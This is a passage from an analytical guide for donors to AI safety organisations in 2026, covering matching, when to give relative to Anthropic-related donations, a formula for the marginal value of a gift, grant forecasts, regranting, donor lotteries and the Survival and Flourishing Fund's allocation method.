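In the same article, published in October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that when outside donors ask for advice, it can typically recommend opportunities it believes are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures’ marginal AI safety funding." If that were true of gifts in general, an outside donor's $50,000 could do as much good as the last $100,000 to $250,000 that Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

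The comparison is with the least valuable grants Good Ventures makes, not with its average grant or with what the donor would have chosen alone. Coefficient Giving makes the claim in an appeal to potential donors and has published no calculation behind the range. It gives four reasons for the claim, some stronger than others.

One argument for outside donations is that AI safety as a whole has too little money. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work. But that shortage applies equally to Good Ventures' last dollar, so it can't explain why an outsider's dollar would do more. Another argument is that independent funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand technical safety funding, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund, was already giving money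 there. However, donors who follow Coefficient Giving's own recommendations can hardly correct mistakes that it hasn't noticed.

The better reasons are that Good Ventures won't fund some good work at all, and that some organisations limit how much they take from it. Coefficient Giving says that such limits can mean a dollar from someone else unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures. That sounds like a doubling, but Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have done something else. Let *q* be the good that a dollar does at the organisation, and *k* the good that Good Ventures' matching dollar would have done elsewhere, with Good Ventures' marginal grant counting as 1. Two dollars reach the organisation, and one leaves its other use:

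value of the donor's dollar = 2*q* − *k*

| Value of a dollar at the organisation | If the matching dollar would have gone to a marginal grant (*k* = 1) | If it would have sat in the bank and done half as much good (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 |

If the organisation is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the match adds nothing, or half as much again if the matching money would otherwise have sat idle. The organisation has to be noticeably better than that marginal grant for matching alone to reach even the bottom of Coefficient Giving's range. Such organisations may well exist, since a limit on Good Ventures' share of funding can stop a very good group from growing.

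One other estimate for work outside Good Ventures' scope comes from Todd, who had helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He judged that groups in the categories Good Ventures had stopped funding faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. This overlaps with the lower part of Coefficient Giving's range, but it is one person's impression of one grant round, and he worked for an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds.

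Both estimates predate the growth in funding in 2026, which has changed the baseline. If Good Ventures now gives so much more that its marginal grant does half as much good as in 2025, a gift three times as good as that grant does only 1.5 times as much good as a marginal grant did in 2025. Other funders are growing too, and by the bulletin's figures their combined giving should rise about fivefold in 2026. Some of that money will have gone to the best of the gaps that Coefficient Giving had in mind.

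A donor with $5,000 may not get the same opportunities. Coefficient Giving offers its advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year. Its staff also publish suggestions for individual donors, but it warns that these are brief and informal, don't necessarily represent its institutional view, and shouldn't be read as a list of its strongest grantees. The 2-to-5-times estimate does not cover these suggestions. A small donor could still do that well by supporting a good group that Good Ventures won't fund, such as some of the conservative policy organisations Coefficient Giving mentions, but has no reason to expect the same from a gift to Redwood.

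## Whether to give now or wait

An organisation that is short of staff may hold a gift for years, while one that is short of money will spend it soon after receiving it. By the earlier estimate, METR's recent commitments could pay its staff for about four years. If nothing else changed, a gift to METR today would pay for work in late 2030.

A firm promise of money for 2028 can help a less secure organisation offer someone a permanent job today. A donor therefore has to decide both when to commit the money and when to hand it over.

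Both decisions depend on what other donors will do, and many people expect AI company employees, especially Anthropic's, to donate much more from 2027 onwards.

### Anthropic's share sale and the pledges

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) divides the stock that might go to charity into several pools, using TechCrunch's estimates for the employees' shares. The table converts all the pools to the offer price.

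| Pool | Value at $83 a share | Legal position | When it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | Some pledges are reportedly binding | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $46 billion | Plan documents set the terms | Depends on the employees' gifts |
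| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not binding | Up to a year after the sale |

These values change daily. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on the third.

No AI safety organisation can count on money from the Public Benefit Fund, which may donate to nonprofits but may also give directly to communities that automation has hurt. According to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the fund's shares can't support lobbying or political contributions. METR takes no money from AI companies in any case.

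The employees' money is more promising. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges.

The founders' pledge is the largest pool and the least certain. Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom. They could keep the pledge without losing their influence over the company, because they could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' joint vote is cast (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). But the historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that few technology executives have "actually managed to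 empty the safe".

Many employees who want to donate can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must schedule sales in advance, often 60 days ahead. The founders' shares are restricted for up to 365 days, though they can sell some after about 180.

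*How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, written before the sale, expected the money to reach donor-advised funds in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Donors can recommend grants from these accounts later, but the money legally belongs to the charity that sponsors the account. The law sets no minimum yearly payout, so the money could stay there long after the sale limits end. Adam Nash, who runs the sponsor Daffy, expects AI employees to give faster than earlier generations did, though he has an interest in saying so.

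### The argument for giving before the wave

Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity group SecureBio Detection, made the best-known case for giving early in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025). He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would increase this year's funding by 9% but next year's by only 1%, so Kaufman would give it now.

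His example assumes that the charity can use the money this year. Let *g* be the number of times larger the charity's funding will be next year, and *s* the share of the gift it can turn into useful work before then. If a dollar's value falls in proportion to total funding, a dollar spent this year does *g* times as much good as one spent next year, while an unspent dollar does no more than a gift made next year:

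value of a dollar given now, relative to one given next year = 1 + (*g* − 1) × *s*

| Next year's funding | Charity can use none of the gift this year | It can use 10% | It can use half | It can use all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 1 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Twice as large | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out investment returns, which slightly favour waiting. If an organisation is so short of staff that it can't use any of the gift this year, the size of the wave doesn't affect whether a donor should give now. If it can use even 10%, a tenfold wave nearly doubles the value of giving early.

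Giving to AI safety as a whole is unlikely to rise tenfold. If 30% of the employees' shares and Anthropic's match went to AI safety over ten years, that would add about $2 billion a year at the offer price. Funders already expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so the total would roughly double. It would rise further if the founders also gave generously or the employees gave faster.

Part of the rise has also happened already, since the field's funding roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Large funders are deliberately spending before the rest of the expected new money arrives. KSL reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to AI wealth. The more large funders do this, the less a small donor gains by giving early. Kaufman's argument is therefore weaker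 now than when he made it.

The wave of donations will also miss some groups. METR refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies, so it can benefit only indirectly, if other donors shift money towards it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes critics of the industry such as PauseAI as unlikely to receive much of the money. A donor to PauseAI US therefore has less reason to hurry than a donor to a technical research group that Anthropic employees like, unless PauseAI US needs the money now.

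Early money is most useful if it helps an organisation spend later money well. Kaufman made this point after learning from experience that programmes take time to grow. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, for example, spent months looking for whatever would stop it from growing quickly. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the transfers, so it secured investment in a supply chain for phones before the expected donations arrived. The closest equivalent for an evaluator would be to hire a research manager or an operations lead in 2026 so that it can take on researchers in 2027.

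*We need unhobbled donors* adds that individuals should pay for neglected projects that very large funders won't start. Its author is highly confident that donors should give early but less sure how much difference it makes.

### The argument from short timelines

Kaufman later gave a reason he considered more important than the wave. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (jefftk, 2026), he wrote that AI capable of transforming the world is coming very quickly, so donors may have only a few years to influence what happens. He and his wife had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings and gave 81%.

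METR's autumn review supports his sense of urgency. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. According to Zvi, METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident in that assessment and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Urgency favours paying for work that can start soon over adding to reserves that nobody will spend before 2030. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the decisions a donor hopes to influence will be made. A gift that spends four years in reserve then has a 41% chance of being used in time. Even if it earned 7% a year, it would do only 54% as much good on average as the same sum spent on equally useful work today. A donor with short timelines should therefore be especially reluctant to give to METR while it has years of funding in reserve, and should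 look for a group that could start work within months.

### The argument for waiting

A donor who waits can see which organisations manage to hire, can give to organisations that don't exist yet, and earns a return in the meantime. Suppose a dollar given to a group now does 100 points of good. If the donor waits a year, the money grows by 7%, and there is a 40% chance that a new organisation appears where a dollar does 150 points of good. Each dollar the donor holds back then does about 128 points of good on average.

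The wave could reverse that result. If it halves the value of every gift made next year, waiting is worth only 64, so the donor should give now if the group can use the money now. But if a staff shortage means the group would keep the gift in reserve until next year, giving now is worth only 50, and the donor does better to wait.

Some people would wait much longer. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that later money could buy AI systems that fully replace human workers, which would ease a shortage of researchers more than anything a donor can buy now. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that by then people may already have lost their influence over events. It favours spending money while people still have some control, and using the AI that already exists.

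MacAskill's argument depends on AI that people can trust to do safety research without checking its work. In the 2026 experiments, agents did well when success was easy to measure and badly when they had to judge which research was worth pursuing. If agents develop that judgement only shortly before they become dangerous, a donor who waited for it would have little time to use it. Keeping a small part of one's money to fund such research later may be sensible, but a donor who keeps all of it is relying on there being a period when AI is good enough to do the work and still safe to use.

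Manifund also argues that gifts made now create opportunities for donors over the next one to five years. New organisations need funding before they have a track record, so if every donor waited for better options, fewer would appear. But one small donor who waits has little effect on this, particularly while Coefficient Giving is looking for founders.

People who wait may also never give. *Giving later* favours investing money and giving it away strategically in the future, but it still recommends putting the money into a donor-advised fund now, partly because a visible gift may encourage others. The fund also prevents donors from taking the money back if they change their minds.

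### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety organisations have relied on expected money before. In 2022 the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, promised large grants through its Future Fund. FTX collapsed that November, and nonprofits that had planned around the grants lost them. By some accounts, people who had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations then had to compete for roughly the amount of funding that had existed before FTX.

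FTX's bankruptcy also allowed creditors to reclaim some grants that had already been paid. Kaufman told Transformer that this wouldn't happen with gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Anthropic also has a real business, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Sataua.

These differences protect gifts that have arrived, but not a group that hires six people because it expects gifts in 2027. A promise of 10,000 Anthropic shares fell in value from $1,115,000 when trading opened to $876,400 at the end of the third day. The $238,600 difference would pay most of the cost of a researcher at $300,000 a year.

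A fall in AI shares could also hit several funders at once. KSL reports that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* quotes Coefficient Giving's warning that much of the funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets". An organisation that lost its Anthropic donors might find its usual funders cutting back at the same time.

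An organisation would be safer creating permanent posts only with money it holds or with firm pledges in dollars. It can still prepare for larger gifts in ways that are easy to reverse, such as interviewing candidates or hiring contractors. A donor whose wealth is mostly in AI shares can help by selling enough to cover a pledge before making it, if sale limits allow.

### Four ways to time a gift

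A donor with $900,000 could fund one researcher or manager for three years. The main options differ in who holds the money while the organisation looks for someone to hire.

| Form of gift | When the charity receives the money | What it can offer a candidate today | If nobody suitable applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cash | Now | Three years' pay | The charity keeps the money |
| Three-year pledge | $300,000 a year | Three years' pay, if the pledge is firm | The charity still receives the money |
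| Donor-advised fund | When the donor recommends a grant | Nothing yet | The donor can choose another charity |
| Pledge conditional on a hire | $300,000 a year from the day the person starts | Three years' pay for that post, if the pledge is firm | The donor can give elsewhere |

Immediate cash is best for an organisation that may soon run out of money or has work ready to start. Palisade could rely on it more than on a wealthy person's intentions.

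A multi-year pledge should be in writing, and the organisation should ask what happens if the donor dies or loses the money. The donor is still committed to paying if the post the pledge is meant to fund stays empty, so a pledge is a poor choice for a donor who wants to stay free to use the money differently.

A donor-advised fund suits someone who needs a tax deduction this year but hasn't chosen a recipient. A donor who earns $5 million a year and gives $300,000 in each of three years loses the deduction on the first $25,000 every year. Putting all $900,000 into a fund in one year loses that deduction only once, which saves $17,500 at a 35% rate of relief. But a donor who hasn't set a deadline can easily put off choosing a recipient for years. One safeguard is to write down now where the money will go if no better option has appeared by the end of 2027.

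A pledge conditional on a hire best suits an organisation that could fill a post but can't afford to keep it. The donor can hold the $900,000 in a donor-advised fund until someone accepts the job. The sponsoring charity legally owns that money, so the donor can promise only to recommend the grants, and should tell the organisation this.

One conditional pledge can also cover several searches. If three organisations each have a one in three chance of finding a suitable manager this year, and their searches are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. There is a 26% chance that two or more succeed, so the donor needs to decide in advance what happens in that case. The simplest rule is to reserve the money for the first organisation that is ready to make an offer, and release it to the others if the candidate declines.

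## How a donor can estimate what the next dollar does

Before settling how to give, a donor needs some idea of how much good the money would do at each organisation. One rough formula combines the supply of staff, displacement and the value of reserves:

value = *G* × *a* × [*h* × (*v* − *w*) ÷ *c* + (1 − *h*) × *r*]

The result is in staff-years. One staff-year is the good that a typical researcher at the organisation does in a year. The table defines each part of the estimate and gives invented values for a gift to an evaluator that struggles to hire.

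| Part | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | The gift | $50,000 |
| *a* | The share that other funders don't displace | 0.5 |
| *h* | The share of the remainder that becomes extra staff time | 0.3 |
| *c* | The full cost of a staff-year, including management, rent and computing | $600,000 |
| *v* | The value of that year at this organisation | 1 |
| *w* | The value of the same year in the person's next-best job | 0.4 |
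| *r* | The value of a dollar the organisation holds in reserve | 0 |

Half of the $50,000 gift displaces money from other funders, which leaves $25,000. The evaluator turns 30% of that, or $7,500, into extra staff time, which buys 0.0125 of a staff-year at $600,000 per staff-year. The person would have done 40% as much good in another job, so the gift adds a net 0.0075 staff-years. At 1,800 hours a year, that is 13.5 hours, or under two working days. Dividing $50,000 by $600,000 without these adjustments would have given 150 hours.

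The donor will probably be least sure of *h* and *a*. The next table shows how many hours the gift adds as they change.

| Share that becomes staff time | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 30% | 5.4 hours | 13.5 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 14.4 hours | 36 hours | 72 hours |

The best case is 80 times the worst, so a donor learns more by narrowing down these two numbers than by refining the others.

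Setting *r* to zero is reasonable for an organisation with four years of money in the bank, but too low for most others. If each dollar in reserve eventually does half as much good as a dollar spent on staff time now, the gift adds 29 hours instead of 13.5. Zvi tells donors not to worry much about modest overfunding because it frees leaders from fundraising, so on his view *r* is rarely zero.

The formula also gives displaced money no value, although the other funder can spend it elsewhere. If the displaced $25,000 goes to a group that turns every dollar into staff time on the same terms, it adds 45 hours, more than three times what the rest of the gift adds at the evaluator. So when an organisation can't use more money, a gift can do the most good by freeing another funder's money for use elsewhere. But if the other funder is short of grantmakers and leaves the money unspent, the gift doesn't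 add those 45 hours.

A donor should also count pay rises only once. By the earlier estimate, hiring one more person at $300,000 can cost $600,000, because existing staff get a rise too. If *c* already includes those rises, *h* should not exclude them.

### The same $50,000 in three places

Suppose the donor is also considering giving $50,000 to a training programme, the full cost of one place. If other funders give $25,000 less as a result, the gift adds half a place. If a full place raises someone's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, the gift adds a tenth of a researcher on average. Over three years, at 1,800 hours a year, that is 540 hours of work. If each hour is worth a third as much as an hour from the evaluator's staff, the gift is worth 180 hours of the staff's time.

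But junior posts are scarce. If only one graduate in four fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the 180 hours fall to 45. The half-place also takes 20 hours of a mentor's time, which leaves 25 hours. That is nearly twice what the gift adds at the evaluator, though most of the benefit comes later.

The third option is a project that brings its own staff, such as a security engineer who would spend some months testing evaluators' systems. No large funder has looked at it, so *a* is 0.9. Nearly all the money pays for the engineer's time, so *h* is also 0.9. A full year of that time costs $150,000. The donor values a year of this testing at 0.6 and a year of the engineer's usual work at 0.1. The gift adds 243 hours, or 203 after subtracting 40 hours of a manager's time.

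| Recipient | Hours added | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that struggles to hire | 13.5 | 30% of the money becomes extra staff time |
| Training programme | 25 | One graduate in four fills a post that would have stayed empty |
| Project with its own staff | 203 | The work is worth 0.6 of a year at the evaluator |

The third result depends on the donor's judgement of the project. If the work is worth 0.2 instead of 0.6, the gift adds only about nine hours, less than the other two, and at 0.1 it wastes the manager's 40 hours.

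A donor comparing options this way doesn't need to know *h* exactly. If half the gift is displaced, the evaluator matches the training programme when *h* is about 56%, so the donor only needs to judge whether the evaluator can turn more than that share of the money into staff time.

### Questions to ask an organisation

A donor can't observe *h* or *a* directly, but an organisation's staff can answer questions that bear on them.

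| Question | Part of the formula | How to read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts are open, and how long has each been open? | *h* | Posts that stay empty for many months at good pay suggest a low *h* |
| How many people refused an offer over pay in the past year? | *h* and *c* | Several refusals suggest that money would bring in staff, at a higher cost per person |
| How many months of runway do you have? | *r* | Under a year, reserves may help with hiring; beyond two or three years, more adds little |
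| What did the last $500,000 change? | *h* | New posts or projects suggest a high *h*; a larger bank balance suggests a low one |
| What would you cut if you had $500,000 less? | *h* and *r* | "Nothing this year" means the next gift will probably go into reserve |
| Does any funder limit its share, or give less when others give more? | *a* | A limit raises *a*; a funder that tops up the budget lowers it |
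| Where did your last five recruits work, and what else might they have done? | *w* | Recruits from other safety groups suggest a high *w* |

The two questions about $500,000 are the most useful, because they concern money just above or below the organisation's present budget. If $150,000 of the last $500,000 paid for people the organisation would not otherwise have employed, *h* was 0.3. But the last $500,000 may have done more than the next will. If it paid for two researchers, but losing $500,000 today would only reduce how long the organisation's reserves last, extra money has probably stopped leading to more hiring, and the donor should assume a lower *h*.

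Some of an organisation's answers are hard to fake because a donor can check them against records. Job advertisements carry dates, and old copies of a staff page show who joined and when. American charities' tax returns are public, so a donor can check spending and reserves, though the figures may be more than a year old. A director who says that the last gift paid for two engineers should be able to name them.

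Answers that lose the organisation a gift also deserve more trust. For example, a director might name another group to fund instead, or admit that a budget cut would change nothing.

Almost any director can claim to have a productive use for another $5 million. If a donor asks what the organisation would cut with less money, the director can name the most appealing project as the first to go. It helps to ask what the organisation actually cut the last time its income fell short. A count of job offers refused over pay is better evidence that low salaries are limiting hiring than a general complaint about them, but candidates don't always give their real reasons.

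Answering a donor's questions also takes up staff time. If a $50,000 gift adds 13.5 hours of work and the donor's questions take two hours of a researcher's time, about 15% of the benefit is lost. For a $5,000 gift, the same questions would take more time than the gift adds. Smaller donors should rely on what an organisation has published or share one set of answers, and organisations could save everyone time by publishing answers once a year.

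### Forecasts for 18 funding proposals

An AI forecasting tool can do some of this research cheaply. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, from August 2026, estimated what donations would change for 18 AI safety proposals. The employee who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum disclosed that FutureSearch sells the tool.

The proposals came from Manifund and other public sources, and each was still open at the end of July. For each one, the tool estimated the chance of success if the donor gave nothing, part of the remaining amount, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The tool ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal.

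FutureSearch counted a proposal as successful if, by the end of 2028, someone outside the project had taken a publicly recorded action that required significant commitment and relied on work done after 1 August 2026. The exact test differed by proposal. ControlAI needed 250 sitting members of the European Parliament or of G7 legislatures outside the US to sign its campaign statements. Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, needed two AI companies or government institutes to document that they had used its tools in official evaluations.

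To isolate the effect of a gift, FutureSearch forecast how the same project would do with and without it. An ordinary forecast for "a world where this project is fully funded" would overstate that effect, since fully funded projects succeed more often partly because funders choose good ones. The forecast for no gift allowed for other donors stepping in, so the estimated gain already partly accounts for displacement.

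The published results rank proposals by the total gain from full funding. Dividing that gain by the amount of money gives a different order:

| Proposal | Full amount | Chance with no gift | Chance with full amount | Gain in points | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Palisade Research | $1.13 million | 40% | 59% | 19 | 1.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
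| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tarbell | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

Of the 18 proposals, ControlAI has the largest total gain but only the sixth-largest gain per dollar. AI Safety Camp has the largest gain per dollar. A donor can't tell from either ranking where a gift does the most good, because the outcomes are so different. Persuading 250 parliamentarians could matter far more than getting established AI safety groups to adopt two pieces of work from a training camp.

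The partial amounts show that each extra dollar does less as an organisation gets more money. ControlAI's first $250,000 raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points and the next $750,000 raises it by 16, so each early dollar does nearly three times as much. The tool also found that, even with full funding, ControlAI would depend on politics and on finding suitable local staff. According to FutureSearch, another grant to Timaeus, a technical research group, would have much less effect because the group had recently received a lot of funding for its researchers.

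The choice of test affects these results a good deal. Tarbell's test required only two citations of its journalism in official proceedings. The tool rated this as likely even without a gift, so a gift could hardly raise the probability. A test requiring ten citations might have shown a much larger gain. FutureSearch also left out proposals that don't suit this kind of test, including a community space and a public awareness project.

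FutureSearch compared its tool with an ordinary Claude agent on three of the proposals. With no gift, the two gave Transluce similar chances, at 21% and 25%. But the agent gave ControlAI 55%, against the tool's 39%, because it accepted the campaign's own count of supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how a developer trained a model, the agent found relevant evidence that the tool had missed, and gave 28% against the tool's 11%.

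The 17-point disagreement about the GPAI Policy Lab is larger than the 16 points that $2.47 million was supposed to add, so a donor should not put much weight on small differences between proposals. The 16-point estimate could still be right, because a tool's estimate of a project's starting chances can be wrong even when its estimate of what money would change is fairly accurate.

Nobody can score the forecasts until the end of 2028. Even then, each project will have received only one level of funding, so the results can't directly show what another level would have done. FutureSearch reports that its tool beats other AI agents on thousands of other questions, but a forecast of whether something will happen is easier to check than a forecast of what a gift would change. FutureSearch did not contact the applicants, and it warns that the tool gives too little attention to red flags that barely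 affect the forecast.

The exercise is most useful as a low-effort first look. The published run used no information about the donor, but FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* explains how to add some. It also explains how to assume that no other funder will replace a refused grant. A donor could roughly estimate *a* by running the forecast with and without that assumption.

### Letting someone else choose

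The simplest option for a donor who can't do this research is to give through a pooled fund, whose managers do it instead. Longview describes its Emerging Challenges Fund as a way to give without investigating each organisation's budget, track record and other likely funding. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each.

That fund is now closing, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. The Long-Term Future Fund, another established choice for small donors, closed in August 2026. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, makes early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and has one full-time member of staff. It had not published any grants by 1 November, so donors have to judge it by its plans and staff. Longview's private funds accept only donors who give more than $100,000.

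#### Regranting through Manifund

Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone how to spend them. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. It publishes the amounts and often the reasons, so a donor can assess a regrantor's thinking before trusting them with money.

Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person notices a few opportunities that others miss. Its best example is Timaeus, which got its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, for which Coefficient Giving approved $160 million. Manifund calculates that the early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

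This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Manifund chose its successes afterwards and measures success by how much a later funder paid, rather than by how much good the work did. The example still shows that regrantors sometimes find a group before large funders do. But they don't always look for unknown groups. In the 2025 programme, the largest recipient was Forethought, which received $365,000 from five regrantors.

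Regrantors often know a project because they know the people. Joel Becker, who works at METR, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and wrote that his colleagues' views had heavily influenced him. This knowledge is the main reason to use regrantors, but it can lead them to favour friends. Published reasons help a donor judge whether a grant reflects useful knowledge or favouritism.

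Manifund thinks regranting suits people who give at least $50,000 a year and don't know the field well. It asks them to add 5% for its costs, so to make up for this, regrantors have to do about 5% more good per dollar than the donor would alone. Donors with at least $50,000 can also become regrantors. Manifund then handles the contracts and payments, which makes it easier to fund individuals and new groups without charitable status, or to lend money instead of giving it.

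#### Donor lotteries

In a *donor lottery*, people put money into a pot and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pot. If 100 people put in $5,000 each, everyone has a 1% chance of directing $500,000, so each still directs $5,000 on average.

The lottery saves research time. If each of the 100 donors spent 50 hours choosing a recipient, together they would spend 5,000 hours. With a lottery, only the winner needs to do the research, and can justify doing it thoroughly. The winner can also do things that no $5,000 donor can, such as meet ControlAI's $100,000 minimum.

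Someone who already knows an excellent project that needs $5,000 should fund it directly, since entering a donor lottery instead would leave it unfunded 99% of the time. The winner may also choose badly or pick a cause the others dislike. The *Donation guide* (2025) recommends lotteries for gifts as small as $1 to $1,000, but a donor would have to find one that is open or organise one with friends.

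#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes its more elaborate way of combining several people's judgement. Each assessor draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the total grant grows. A program then goes through the assessors in turn, each time giving some money to the applicant for whom the next dollar would do the most good according to that assessor's curves. The assessors discuss the results and revise their curves. The funders draw similar curves to decide how much money each assessor should direct.

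The method favours applicants that one assessor is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. Suppose two assessors each have $200,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The first thinks applicant A is excellent, but the second thinks it is worthless. Both think applicant B is fairly good.

| Value of each $100,000 | First assessor | Second assessor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first step | 90 | 0 | 45 |
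| A, second step | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| B, first step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B, second step | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| B, third step | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| B, fourth step | 47 | 47 | 47 |

When the assessors take turns, the first gives $200,000 to A and the second gives $200,000 to B. If the fund used the average values instead, B would get all $400,000.

Since 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also included a simulated assessor that uses the average of everyone's curves. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated assessor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, got nearly all of its $1.6 million from one group of three assessors and nothing from the simulated one.

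Much of that round's money depended on outside donors. The $548,000 recommended for METR included $428,000 in matching pledges, which the fund would pay only as others gave. If a donor's dollar brings in a matching dollar that no one else's gift would have brought in, *a* can be greater than 1. A donor should check whether any of the pledge is left.

A round of the process takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a group about to lose a recruit. Assessors also have little time for each applicant. Zvi worked well beyond the required hours in two rounds and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. In 2026 the head of the organisation that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays.

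Small donors can't easily give through the fund, but they can use its published recommendations to find groups to consider. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, uses a similar method and accepts other donors. It charges 5% and asks for donors who might give at least $50,000 in a round. It hoped to direct about $45 million in its first round, but had not published the results by 1 November.

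### Local knowledge or deference

Zvi urges donors to back people other funders have missed. He is most enthusiastic about projects that a donor understands well but that are hard to explain to a large funder. Other donors can also take such a gift as a sign that the project is worth a look. He encourages donors to compare notes with people they trust, but worries when they leave too many decisions to large institutions.

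A small gift can sometimes bring in a large funder. Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research began with $8,000 from one regrantor, Neel Nanda. Manifund reports that a forum post about the project then led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest.

The case for deferring is that professionals see more projects and know more about each one, including whether another grant is about to arrive. Someone who knows only a few projects can easily overrate the best of them, especially if a friend runs it. A donor can correct for this by moving the estimate towards what a typical project achieves:

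corrected estimate = typical value + *k* × (donor's estimate − typical value)

*k* is how far the donor can trust their own judgement, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Suppose a typical project does 1 unit of good per dollar, a well-run fund achieves 2, and the donor estimates that a friend's project would achieve 5. If *k* is 0.2, the corrected estimate for the friend's project is 1 + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 1.8, so the fund is the better choice. If *k* is 0.7, the corrected estimate is 3.8, so the friend's project is better. The two options are equal when *k* is 0.25.

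A donor who has worked beside a researcher for two years, and knows that no large funder has heard of the project, might reasonably use 0.7. A donor who has only read a proposal and liked it should use a much lower number, because professionals may have already turned it down. Zvi's advice and the case for deferring suit donors with different knowledge, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The size of the gift determines how much research is worthwhile. Suppose 50 hours of research lets a donor do 30% more good per dollar. For a $1,000 gift, that is like adding $300, or $6 for each hour of research. For a $50,000 gift it is $300 an hour, and for a $500,000 gift it is $3,000 an hour. The $1,000 donor would do better to spend the time earning more money to give, and the $500,000 donor might hire someone to help. Zvi also suggests matching the effort to the sum, and warns small donors not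 to let the research put them off giving. He considers organisations that pass money on to others a reasonable choice for small donors.

| Gift | An hour or two to spend | Several days or more to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | A pooled fund, or a group that a trusted person recommends | A project the donor knows personally, or a donor lottery |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | A pooled fund, or a regrantor whose published reasons the donor finds convincing | A direct gift, after reading accounts and job advertisements |
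| $50,000 to $250,000 | Regranting, or Lightcone Commons | The full set of questions, or becoming a regrantor |
| Over $250,000 a year | Advice from a large funder | The donor's own research, perhaps with paid help |

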